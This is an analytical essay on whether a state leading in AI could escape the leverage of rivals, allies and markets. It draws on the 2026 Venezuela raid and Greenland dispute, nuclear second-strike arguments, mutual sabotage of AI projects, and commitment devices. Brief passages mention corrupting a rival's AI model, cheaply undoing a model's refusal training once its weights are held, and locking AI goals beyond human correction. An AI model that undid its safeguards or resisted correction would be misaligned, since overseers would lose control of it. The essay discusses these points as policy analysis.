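Early on 3 January 2026, American forces struck targets around Caracas, seized Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Cuba said 32 of its citizens died in the raid. Russia and China, Maduro's most powerful friends, condemned it at the Security Council but sent no help. President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela for the time being and that American companies would go into its oil industry. In practice he dealt with Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, who took over as acting president.

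The raid is close to what a realist would predict. Venezuela had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it, and Congress narrowly failed to limit further action. But earlier presidents had the same military advantage over Venezuela and never used it this way. The gap in power made it possible for Trump to seize Maduro, but something about Trump or his government has to explain the decision to do it. The gap also does not explain why he stopped short of an occupation. He may have remembered Iraq, worried about voters, or found that Rodríguez would give him much of what he wanted.

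Trump had wanted Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO ally, for years. After the Venezuelan raid he pressed harder for it, and the White House said that using the military was an option. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American attack on an ally would end NATO. Several European countries sent small numbers of soldiers to Greenland.

On 17 January Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on goods from Denmark and seven other European countries, starting on 1 February and rising to 25 percent in June unless they agreed to a sale of Greenland. The European Union already had a list of American goods worth €93 billion on which it could impose tariffs. President Macron of France also wanted the EU to use its anti-coercion instrument, which lets it restrict a bullying country's access to European markets. The S&P 500 fell about 2 percent on 20 January,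 the first day American stock markets opened after the announcement. Members of both parties in Congress objected, and a bipartisan group had gone to Copenhagen to reassure the Danes.

On 21 January Trump said in Davos that he would not use force. Hours later, after meeting Mark Rutte, the secretary general of NATO, he said they had reached the framework of a deal on Greenland and the Arctic, and he dropped the tariffs. Denmark insisted that it had not offered to negotiate sovereignty.

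Trump retreated a day after the market fall, which may have influenced him. He had also paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after turmoil in the bond market. But he dismissed the latest fall as "peanuts" compared with how far shares had risen. Greenland also did not cause all of the market turmoil, because Japanese government bonds were falling sharply that day, mainly over worries about Japan's own budget.

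The other explanations for Trump's retreat have similar problems. Europe had not begun to retaliate, and its governments disagreed about how far to go. Congress had not passed anything to stop him. Rutte's offer gave him a success to announce, but a 1951 agreement already let the United States keep bases in Greenland, so it is unclear how much he gained. He may also have meant the tariffs as a bargaining threat from the start, in which case nobody forced him to retreat.

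The causes were connected, too. Investors sold shares partly because they expected Europe to retaliate, and the fall in shares gave members of Congress who worried about the economy more reason to worry. Rutte could offer Trump a way out because Trump was already under pressure. It may therefore be a mistake to credit the retreat to any one of these causes. The order of events cannot show whether Trump would have backed down if one of them had been missing, but records of what his advisers told him that week could.

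Trump ordered the raid on Caracas and backed down over Greenland in the same month, while saying that his own morality was his only limit. Over Greenland, he faced a market fall and threats of retaliation from a group of large economies. The raid caused no comparable market fall, and no such group threatened to retaliate for it. This gives some support to the view that leverage mattered more than conscience, but the cases also differ in other ways. Maduro was a widely disliked ruler under an American indictment, while Denmark was a democracy and an ally. Many Americans who were glad to see Maduro go thought it wrong to take land from Denmark. Norms may have affected how much opposition each plan met, even if they had little direct effect on Trump.

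### Evidence from states that still faced opposition

No state in these cases was fully dominant. Britain could not ignore France or the United States, and the United States has always faced people at home and abroad who could make its policies harder to carry out. The cases therefore show how conduct changes as opposition weakens. Any conclusion about what happens when opposition disappears is an extrapolation beyond anything historians have observed.

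Extrapolating from past dominant states to one that faces no countervailing power is risky, even where the pattern is clear. Conduct might keep worsening gradually as the last sources of leverage disappear, or it might change suddenly when a government realises that none are left. It might hardly change at all if the government had wanted little from others. Historians can also easily underestimate how much opposition restrained a government, because a government that drops a plan when it expects resistance may leave little trace of the plan.

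Some victims had almost no leverage of their own, yet their fates differed. Athens killed the men of Melos, the United States uprooted the people of Bikini, and Britain stopped its ships from carrying Africans into slavery. The victims' weakness cannot explain these differences. But in each case the stronger state also had other powers to think about. Athens was fighting for its empire, the United States was worried about the Soviet Union, and Britain was at war with Napoleon when Parliament voted to abolish the slave trade in 1807. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies, which made it easier for abolitionists to present their cause as proof that Britain was morally superior to its enemy.

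## Whether advanced AI would remove the leverage of rivals, allies and markets

No state in history has escaped every source of opposition, but some writers expect AI to produce one that does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that whoever controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, could quite possibly overpower any military that lacked it, even a nuclear-armed one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his forecasts of superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

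Other countries could then neither defend themselves nor retaliate. They might still refuse to sell chips or lend money to the leading country, but a country whose machines did most of its work might need little from anyone. Whether this could happen depends on how large a lead AI can give one country, and on whether that lead would let it do without what other countries can now withhold and withstand the harm they can now inflict.

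### How a lead of months could grow

The argument begins with AI that does AI research. In 2025 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, and improvements made after the main training run added roughly another threefold gain. Together these gains were equivalent to increasing computing power more than thirtyfold each year.

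If effective computing grows thirtyfold a year, a country six months behind has about a fifth as much as the leader. Suppose AI researchers then made progress ten times faster. Six months would bring as much progress as five years did before, and the leader would have 30⁵, or about 24 million, times as much effective computing. This is why Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months could be decisive. The real gap would be much smaller, because software cannot build power stations or chip factories ten times faster, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself forecasts less acceleration in fields that need slow experiments.

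A large lead in AI capability does not by itself give a country military dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI advances through a series of levels. A country with a very advanced system might defeat any country that had only today's AI but fail against one that was a single level behind. If each level is a modest improvement on the last, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage over its closest rival. But the paper also acknowledges that each new system might find more efficient algorithms for the next, which could produce substantial leads.

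### Whether one country could outgrow all the others

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility, calling its own conclusions speculative. When all economies grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output stay the same. AI could change this by letting a country spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which produce more output, which pays for more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, and the biggest economy would grow fastest. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

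Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. Suppose the leader produces 60, the rest of the world produces 40, and k is 0.0005. The leader begins by growing 3 percent a year and the others 2 percent. After 30 years the leader produces 600 and the others 100. Three years later it produces 6,000 and they produce about 118. (The formula soon gives infinite output, so real growth would have to slow down at some point.)

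A leading country can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, and if all other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. But Forethought thinks AI could lift the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the United States would have about 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

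A country with that share would still depend on others for essential goods. Forethought supposes that ending trade would cut every country's output to a third. The leading country would be much poorer for a time but would keep its share, and if its economy later doubled every year, it would soon recover. Its partners might therefore accept bad terms to keep trading with it.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. Countries behind the leader can buy its products and take them apart instead of making each discovery themselves. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. Forethought imagines American AI teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. The robots would then be in Germany, along with much of the knowledge of how to make them. Forethought tentatively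 concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. Such an effort might come from a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had seized power in the leading country.

A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought it underrated the leader's ability to keep secrets. If AI systems did all the research, the reader argued, no human employee would know enough to leak it and foreign agencies would have nobody to recruit. The reader thought even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, unless the others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The disagreement is partly about who would work in the laboratories and partly about whether the leader would sell its best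 technology abroad, and laboratory secrecy would not settle the second question.

Allies who joined such a bloc would have reason to be cautious, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this risk would stop a bloc united by ideology, and it would not stop a country acting alone.

### Disarming a nuclear power

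Even an enormous economic lead may not make other countries obey. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, point out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. They had made their case in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article. They argue that a country can resist such pressure as long as it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Horowitz (2026) likewise thinks that AI's effect on nuclear stability fundamentally depends on second-strike capabilities.

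An attacker could try to remove this capability by destroying all the weapons, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI would help with each but make none of them easy.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. AI might pick out a faint trace by combining readings from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one could be catastrophic. Trucks that carry missiles are easier for AI to spot in satellite images, but their crews can respond with netting and dummy vehicles, neither of which requires advanced technology.

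The communications are also hard to destroy completely. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. Winter-Levy regards cyberattacks as the greatest uncertainty, because AI may find weaknesses that nobody knows about. But an attacker cannot test the attack on the real network without risking the war it hopes to avoid.

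An attacker trying to destroy all of a country's launchers would need a near-perfect success rate against each one. If the country has 300 separate launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. With a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher, it rises to about 74 percent, which still leaves roughly one chance in four that something survives. This calculation treats the launchers as independent, so an attack that disabled all of them through one shared fault could do much better.

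*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the prize must be before a first strike is worth attempting:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike completely disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it does not, and I is the cost of mounting it. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, an attacker with an even chance of success needs a prize of at least 1,020. The required prize falls to about 122 at a 90 percent chance and about 20 at 99 percent. Deterrence can therefore weaken very quickly over the last few percentage points, even short of certainty. The paper contrasts this with a race to build AI as capable as people, where it assumes that the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot strike back. A state then gains no safety by waiting. But if the loser's submarines would survive, the winner must again account for D, so the result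 depends mostly on the assumption that the loser cannot strike back.

Leaders also disagree about how much damage is too much. Many academic strategists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long put more value on limiting the damage, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A president who agrees with them might consider the United States dominant well before it could disarm an enemy completely.

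The strongest argument that AI could make it feasible to disarm a nuclear rival is in Pimpale (2026), *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that cost, rather than physics, has protected nuclear weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the country with the missiles can always afford to build more. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and missile trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands.

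The weak point is how far the interceptor's cost could fall. A tenfold cut would bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile, but in Pimpale's example of a reversed balance the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold cut. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, 31 to 51 percent of spending goes on producing what they sell, including welding, assembly and materials. If even a fifth of a product's cost is physical work and materials that do not get cheaper, free intellectual labour can cut the total at most fivefold. Robots might reduce the rest, though Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on them. The defender can also use decoys, which usually cost much less than interceptors.

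Speed matters as much as cost. OpenAI has considered a hypothetical in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. The United States is building a class of twelve submarines meant to serve for decades, and before the last one sailed, detection would have advanced beyond what their designers planned for. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast advance could temporarily allow one country to disarm another. The danger would be greatest if the advance were in software that analyzes existing satellite images, because rivals would have no new equipment to notice. Still, an army takes time to test a system and rewrite its plans, and a president who attacked because AI had reportedly found every Chinese warhead would risk the destruction of American cities if it had missed any.

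Patell and Guest say that a decisive strategic advantage would need "a battery of demanding technical conditions", citing Mitre and colleagues, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, and forthcoming work by Coates. They report that Coates thinks those conditions make such an advantage unlikely. Nobody has built the technology yet, so this is a judgement, but those who doubt that a state could gain such an advantage have at least specified what the attacker would have to do.

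Losing its deterrent could also make a country's remaining weapons more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states might automate launch decisions, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. This could preserve a country's leverage, but at a greater risk of starting a war by mistake.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals could act before another state is able to disarm them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival become dominant. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could begin with cyberattacks, move on to corrupting an AI model, and end with destroying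 data centres or chip supplies. The threat alone might persuade countries to hold back, but the standoff would remain stable only if each side could see what the other was building and had the means to damage it.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that both conditions would hold. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. The leading state might hide a project underground or spread it across many sites. It could also rebuild a wrecked data centre or move the work elsewhere, so the saboteur might start a conflict and gain only a delay. They also note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear retaliation, so the threat of sabotage might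 not restrain the United States.

A *Superintelligence Strategy* co-author replied in the comments that a workable red line does exist, which is thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. This would probably take months to produce a decisive lead, and a rival could detect and disrupt it. The co-author also counted stealing a model as sabotage, because theft narrows the gap. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states will feel the urge to sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this into deterrence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, answers that seeing what a rival is doing is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* allows. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the conditions for this kind of deterrence. It discusses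 an earlier proposal to bomb rogue data centres, which assumed that outsiders could detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time.

Nobody has tested whether the threat of sabotage would restrain the state leading in AI. The critics seem right that sabotage is a less dependable threat than nuclear retaliation, but the leading state cannot be sure that a frightened rival will stay passive. The threat lasts only until the leading state has trained a system that can protect its data centres. It is also mainly major powers that can make the threat, and they would use it to protect themselves. China might attack an American data centre to avoid being dominated, but it is much less likely to attack one in response to American mistreatment of a small island.

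### Models and chips

For now, the most obvious check on an AI leader is that another country is close behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. By June 2026 the filmmaker and technology investor Charles Ferguson thought China's AI industry was "approaching parity", though his *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) is an opinion piece. Even if China's published models reached parity, the country could still have less computing power. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China about 15 percent.

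Other countries can also download open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run. Many of the strongest are Chinese, so open models lag the best closed models by roughly as much as China does. An American government could not recall a model already running in Brazil or India. But running a model takes chips, and a downloaded copy does not improve by itself. Open models would give weaker countries much less protection if the leading developers stopped publishing new ones, or if AI research sped up so much that a six-month lag became decisive.

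Some of America's allies have leverage over it through the chip supply chain. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the fast memory that AI processors need, alongside America's Micron. Forethought observes that no country could make advanced chips entirely by itself without a severe short-term loss of productivity.

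Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would find it hard to use their leverage over the chip supply chain. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and all three need American customers, software or components. So far the United States has used the supply chain more effectively than anyone has used it against the United States. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. An embargo would also act slowly, since the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years. It would hurt most while the leader was still expanding fast, which may be when allies are most anxious to stay on good terms.

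The United States could end this dependence by building enough factories, chipmaking machines and memory plants at home, and TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona. Making ASML's machines would be harder, because the company relies on thousands of suppliers and decades of experience. Advanced AI might shorten the engineering work considerably, but people would still have to polish the mirrors and build the plant unless robots could do it.

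Allies can also withhold territory. American early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain detect missiles coming over the Arctic, and a leader planning to block retaliation would need good warning. The satellites that Pimpale describes could eventually make those sites less important.

### Customers and capital

The European Union can act through the companies that build AI. Its AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI. The limit is €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.5 billion over one of its models. If it earned €10 billion a year in Europe, it would probably comply rather than leave.

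But the act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Europe could fine an American company over an unsafe chatbot but not over software that helped the American air force choose targets. A company might also threaten to withdraw first. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Europe's leverage would largely disappear if its hospitals and factories came to depend on American AI while the developers earned most of their money elsewhere. European companies could preserve some of that leverage by developing models good enough to replace the American ones.

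AI developers also need large investments from outside. Segal reports that private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion that the US government invested in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Some of the money comes from abroad, and Japan's SoftBank, for example, has invested heavily in OpenAI. Investors could demand limits on how a government uses the technology, but they more often ask when they will make a profit. A developer could ignore them if it earned enough to pay for its own data centres or if the government decided to fund it.

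Investors can also discipline a state directly if it has to borrow and import. Suppose a government owes as much as the country produces in a year, and a reckless act abroad makes lenders demand 6 percent interest instead of 4. As the government replaces its old loans, the extra interest will rise to 2 percent of national output a year. If investors also sell the currency, imported fuel and machinery will become more expensive. The fall in American share prices during the Greenland dispute may have reminded Trump of such costs.

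Very fast growth would weaken this pressure. If a government owes 100 percent of output and adds the 6 percent interest to its debt, the debt rises to about 104 percent of output after a year of 2 percent growth, but falls to about 82 percent after a year of 30 percent growth. A state whose own machines produced most of what it needed could also import less. But until that growth arrives, a country that borrows heavily to build data centres and power stations is more exposed to its lenders, so markets could have the most leverage over it shortly before the growth begins.

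### Leading without being impossible to oppose

A state may have the best AI models and the most computing power and still face opponents who can impose consequences for its actions. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the United States was in this position. Its AI did not give it a clear victory over Iran, a country without nuclear weapons. Segal reports that Claude was supporting American military operations there, but Ferguson concludes that the United States lost a war it should have won, because it lacked the huge numbers of drones needed to find Iran's launchers and protect shipping in the Gulf. The Pentagon had planned to raise production to 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026.

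Ferguson does not think this will last. He expects major powers to gain more from AI than small ones once they reorganise their armed forces around it, and he blames America's failure on obsolete weapons and slow institutions. If he is right, a country could lead in AI for years and then quickly become much more powerful once its arms production and military command had adapted to the technology. Governments that judged its strength by its last war would be slow to notice the change. But China makes far more drones than the United States, so it could turn a smaller AI lead into greater military power.

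How much opposition a state faces also depends on whom it wants to coerce. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and those weapons protect mainly their owners and a few close allies. China could keep every missile it has, remain six months behind in AI, and still not defend a country like Venezuela. The arguments that AI would not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage are strongest when the target is Russia or China. Most countries cannot launch a nuclear second strike, make no essential part of an AI chip, and buy too little for their trade to give them leverage. The United States could become a state that many of them had no means of opposing, even without a decisive advantage over China.

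## Whether a state can bind itself before it becomes dominant

Other countries may lose their leverage over the state that leads in AI, but they could use it now to ask for limits that would still hold afterwards. Such limits would provide the lasting restraint that realists call for.

The postwar institutions Ikenberry describes were a bargain of this kind, but the United States still wanted a lot from its partners afterward. It is harder to see why a state would keep a promise once it no longer needs anyone.

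### Why a promise may not survive a shift in power

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that this holds under very broad conditions and finds essentially two reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength or determination and a motive to bluff about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement, which scholars call the commitment problem.

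Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and a war would cost each of them 10, so fighting is worth 40 to either. Both would do better if the first country took 55 and the second took 45. But everyone expects the first country to have a 95 percent chance of winning next year. Fighting will then be worth 85 to it, much more than the 55 it agreed to. The second country will have so little chance of winning that it will have to accept almost any terms. It can foresee this, so it does better to fight now for 40 than to sign an agreement that will soon be worth almost nothing.

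Neither country is misinformed or wants a war for its own sake. The first would gladly guarantee the second its 45, because peace is worth 55 to the first and a war now is worth only 40, but it has no way to make the guarantee believable.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that much the same mechanism lies behind preventive wars, attacks by countries that gain from striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. One of his examples is Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. The border region Hitler demanded contained the country's main fortifications, so giving it up made his next demand harder to resist, and his troops were in Prague within six months.

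*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI. It claims that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence. If so, the leading state has its own reason to bind itself, because a rival that does not believe the leader's promises may attack while it still can.

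### What would make a promise believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not engage in "trampling", which means using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. They are mainly concerned with American security. Even a preventive war that the United States won would probably be extremely damaging, so it might be worth giving up the ability to trample others to avoid one. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

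They identify two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would worry the United States today might mean little to a far richer and stronger United States. The second is the type shift problem. A state that is peaceful now may have new leaders by the time it becomes dominant, or the same leaders may want different things. The experiments in which students became more selfish as they gained power give adversaries some reason to worry about this. Patell and Guest show that a rival should refrain from preventive war only if

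p ≤ c / V

where p is the chance that a peaceful state turns aggressive, c is what a preventive war would cost the rival, and V is what the rival would lose by being trampled. If war would cost it 20 and being trampled would cost it 100, the rival should hold back only if it puts the chance at 20 percent or less.

A state can try to show its intentions by accepting some cost, which scholars call sending a costly signal. Patell and Guest use four kinds of these signals described by the political scientist Kai Quek.

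| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Weakness for a state about to become dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Voters may not object, and foreigners may have lost their leverage |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a base abroad to show support for an ally | An aggressive state will pay too |
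| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | An aggressive state will pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | A deposit held by a third party | The deposit may be small compared with the gains from aggression |

Suppose an aggressive state expects to gain 100 by exploiting its rival, a restrained state would gain nothing by doing so, and either would lose 30 in a preventive war. The rival cannot tell which kind of state it faces by seeing it accept a sunk cost of 20, because either kind would accept that to avoid war. The restrained state would lose 20 instead of 30, and the aggressive state would still gain 80. A larger sunk cost would not help, because the restrained state would rather fight than give up more than 30, whereas the aggressive state would give up as much as 130.

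A penalty on aggression itself works better. With a penalty of 120, the aggressive state would lose 20 by trampling its rival, so it leaves the rival alone. Both kinds of state accept the penalty and behave well, so the rival still cannot tell which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. With a penalty of only 60, the aggressive state would accept the arrangement, wait until it was dominant, and then trample its rival for a net gain of 40.

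An aggressive state might sometimes reveal itself by refusing the penalty. Suppose its leaders are so afraid of being overtaken that they value leaving their advantage unused at −40. A penalty of 140 would make trampling worth −40 too, so they would prefer a preventive war now, at −30. Patell and Guest show that a penalty can separate the two kinds of state only in cases like this, where the aggressive state prefers war to leaving its advantage unused.

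A state could try to make its own aggression impossible, instead of ensuring that aggression would hurt its own interests. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities it would need for aggression, such as designing devastating new weapons, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would not have to care who was president or how rich the United States had become.

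### Who could check each limit, and who could undo it

AI developers write model specifications, documents that describe how they want their systems to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that these include respect for other countries' sovereignty. Anyone can read a published specification, but a foreign government could not easily tell whether the American military's own models followed it. Developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply undo much of its training to refuse. And the government can choose another supplier, as the Pentagon was free to do when Anthropic would not lift its two limits on Claude.

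A related proposal is to build AI that obeys laws or treaties. The United States could not rewrite the UN Charter alone, so a system that followed the Charter would be held to a standard that other countries helped to set. But somebody would still have to decide what the Charter allowed. Patell and Guest note that the American government partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran as defending another country, and that it could justify trampling in a similar way. A president who thinks he has the authority to decide what international law means could have the system trained on his reading of it.

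Limits in the hardware might be easier for outsiders to check. Engineers have proposed mechanisms on AI chips that would restrict how they are used, though these might need several more years of development. Foreign inspectors could examine the chips, but they would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret data centre of unrestricted ones. That might mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the country. The United States could escape the limit by making chips without the mechanism, which would be easier once it no longer relied on factories in Taiwan.

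It is also hard to define what such a limit should forbid. An AI system barred from designing weapons might still help invent a sensor or a material that a weapon needs. AI systems also help build their successors, so the guarantee would last only as long as each generation passed the limit on to the next.

A deposit would be less technically demanding. The United States would place something valuable in escrow with a third party and forfeit it if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest placing a large number of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. Americans could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The host could count the chips itself and would probably not need inspectors to notice a major attack.

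The power shift problem still applies. A deposit of 120 deters a state that would gain 100 from aggression. If AI raises the possible gain to 1,000, the same deposit no longer deters the state, unless it has been required to keep adding to it. Deposited chips also lose value as newer ones arrive. Patell and Guest mention famous historical artefacts, which would not become more plentiful, but Congress seems unlikely to send the Declaration of Independence to Geneva. A dominant state might also take the deposit back by force, though it would have to attack the host and its victim at about the same time.

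Of these proposals, escrow comes closest to accountability as Grant and Keohane define it. The host would judge the United States by an agreed standard and could impose a sanction, but only if it dared to destroy the property of the world's strongest country.

American law already puts some limits on the use of force. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of starting military action and end it within 60 days if Congress has not approved it. Administrations have found ways around these limits. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", and in 2018 the Trump administration argued that strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest think requiring the president to consult Congress first would make it harder to exploit a decisive advantage, but the effect would depend heavily on the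 wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It might not have covered an attack by machines, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon.

Foreign governments can read such a law and follow the debates in Congress, but they cannot see covert operations, which the president can report to only eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances. A later Congress could also repeal the law, and the narrow votes over Venezuela in January 2026 suggest that Congress may not assert itself even when an operation is public.

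A more speculative idea is to build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked. Locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, because they stop anyone from firing the weapons without authorisation. But the government holds the codes, so the locks protect it from its own officers without protecting its enemies. A government might also feed false data to the new weapons so that they detect an attack that had not happened. A missile that disables itself over a particular country would be simpler to make, since it would only need to detect its own location. Rivals would still have to check that the United States had no other weapons it could use instead.

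Patell and Guest don't expect any one of the near-term measures to be enough. They suggest combining several, so that a government would have to get around all of them. They concede that the escrow and weapons proposals are far outside anything American officials would consider today.

### Whether people punish a broken promise

A public promise is the easiest of these devices to arrange, but it binds a state only if the state suffers for breaking it. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested whether a country loses credibility abroad when it breaks a commitment to peace. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military buildup. Half of them also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment (to a peaceful rise for China, to military restraint for Japan). All of them then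 said how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's average score by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and the share of people who thought they would believe China fell by 18 percentage points. Japan's score fell by only 0.16. The share who thought they would believe Japan fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Takei suggests that people judge a rival's bad behaviour more harshly than an ally's.

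The result was weaker on other measures. Participants who learned of the breach trusted both governments less, but they were not significantly less willing to work with either, and these measures showed no sign that the breach hurt China more than Japan. People may therefore stop believing a country but continue to deal with it, which is roughly what a dominant state would want. If people also forgive their allies more easily, a dominant state's allies may do little to help its victims.

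This experiment concerned onlookers in another country. Takei reports mixed evidence on whether voters punish their own leaders. Two earlier experiments found that people disapproved of a leader who broke a commitment to peace, but an attempt to repeat one of them did not find the effect. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters might mind more if the promise were to a friendly country, though the Japanese result is not encouraging.

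### Enforcers and permanent limits

Every penalty needs someone to enforce it, so Patell and Guest look for ways to make enforcement automatic. They find a partial model in the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. If a party reported a serious breach by Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the next month without anyone having to win a vote.

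But the sanctions depended on governments to apply them, and Russia and China refused to recognise them. They also applied only to Iran, so the procedure provided no penalty when the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018. A rule that takes effect automatically may save weaker states from having to agree on a response, but it will not help them much if they lack the means to carry one out.

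A machine could replace the enforcer. One proposal is a switch that would cut the power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The United States would have to build the switch and refrain from disabling it, and it could build other data centres without one. It would also worry that an enemy might disarm it by forging evidence of a first strike. The harsher the penalty, the more reason the United States would have to insist on some way of cancelling it, which an aggressive president could then use.

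The alternative, a limit that cannot be reversed, has its own dangers. For a rule to last through many generations of AI systems, designers would have to make the systems' goals difficult for people to change. The ability to change those goals is one of the main safeguards against accidents with powerful AI. The same methods could also lock in a rule that was malicious or turned out to be wrong. A strict rule against violating sovereignty would have protected Brazil's slave traders from the British navy in 1850. An exception for good causes would have allowed the navy to intervene, but it would also give a dominant state an excuse to violate other states' sovereignty.

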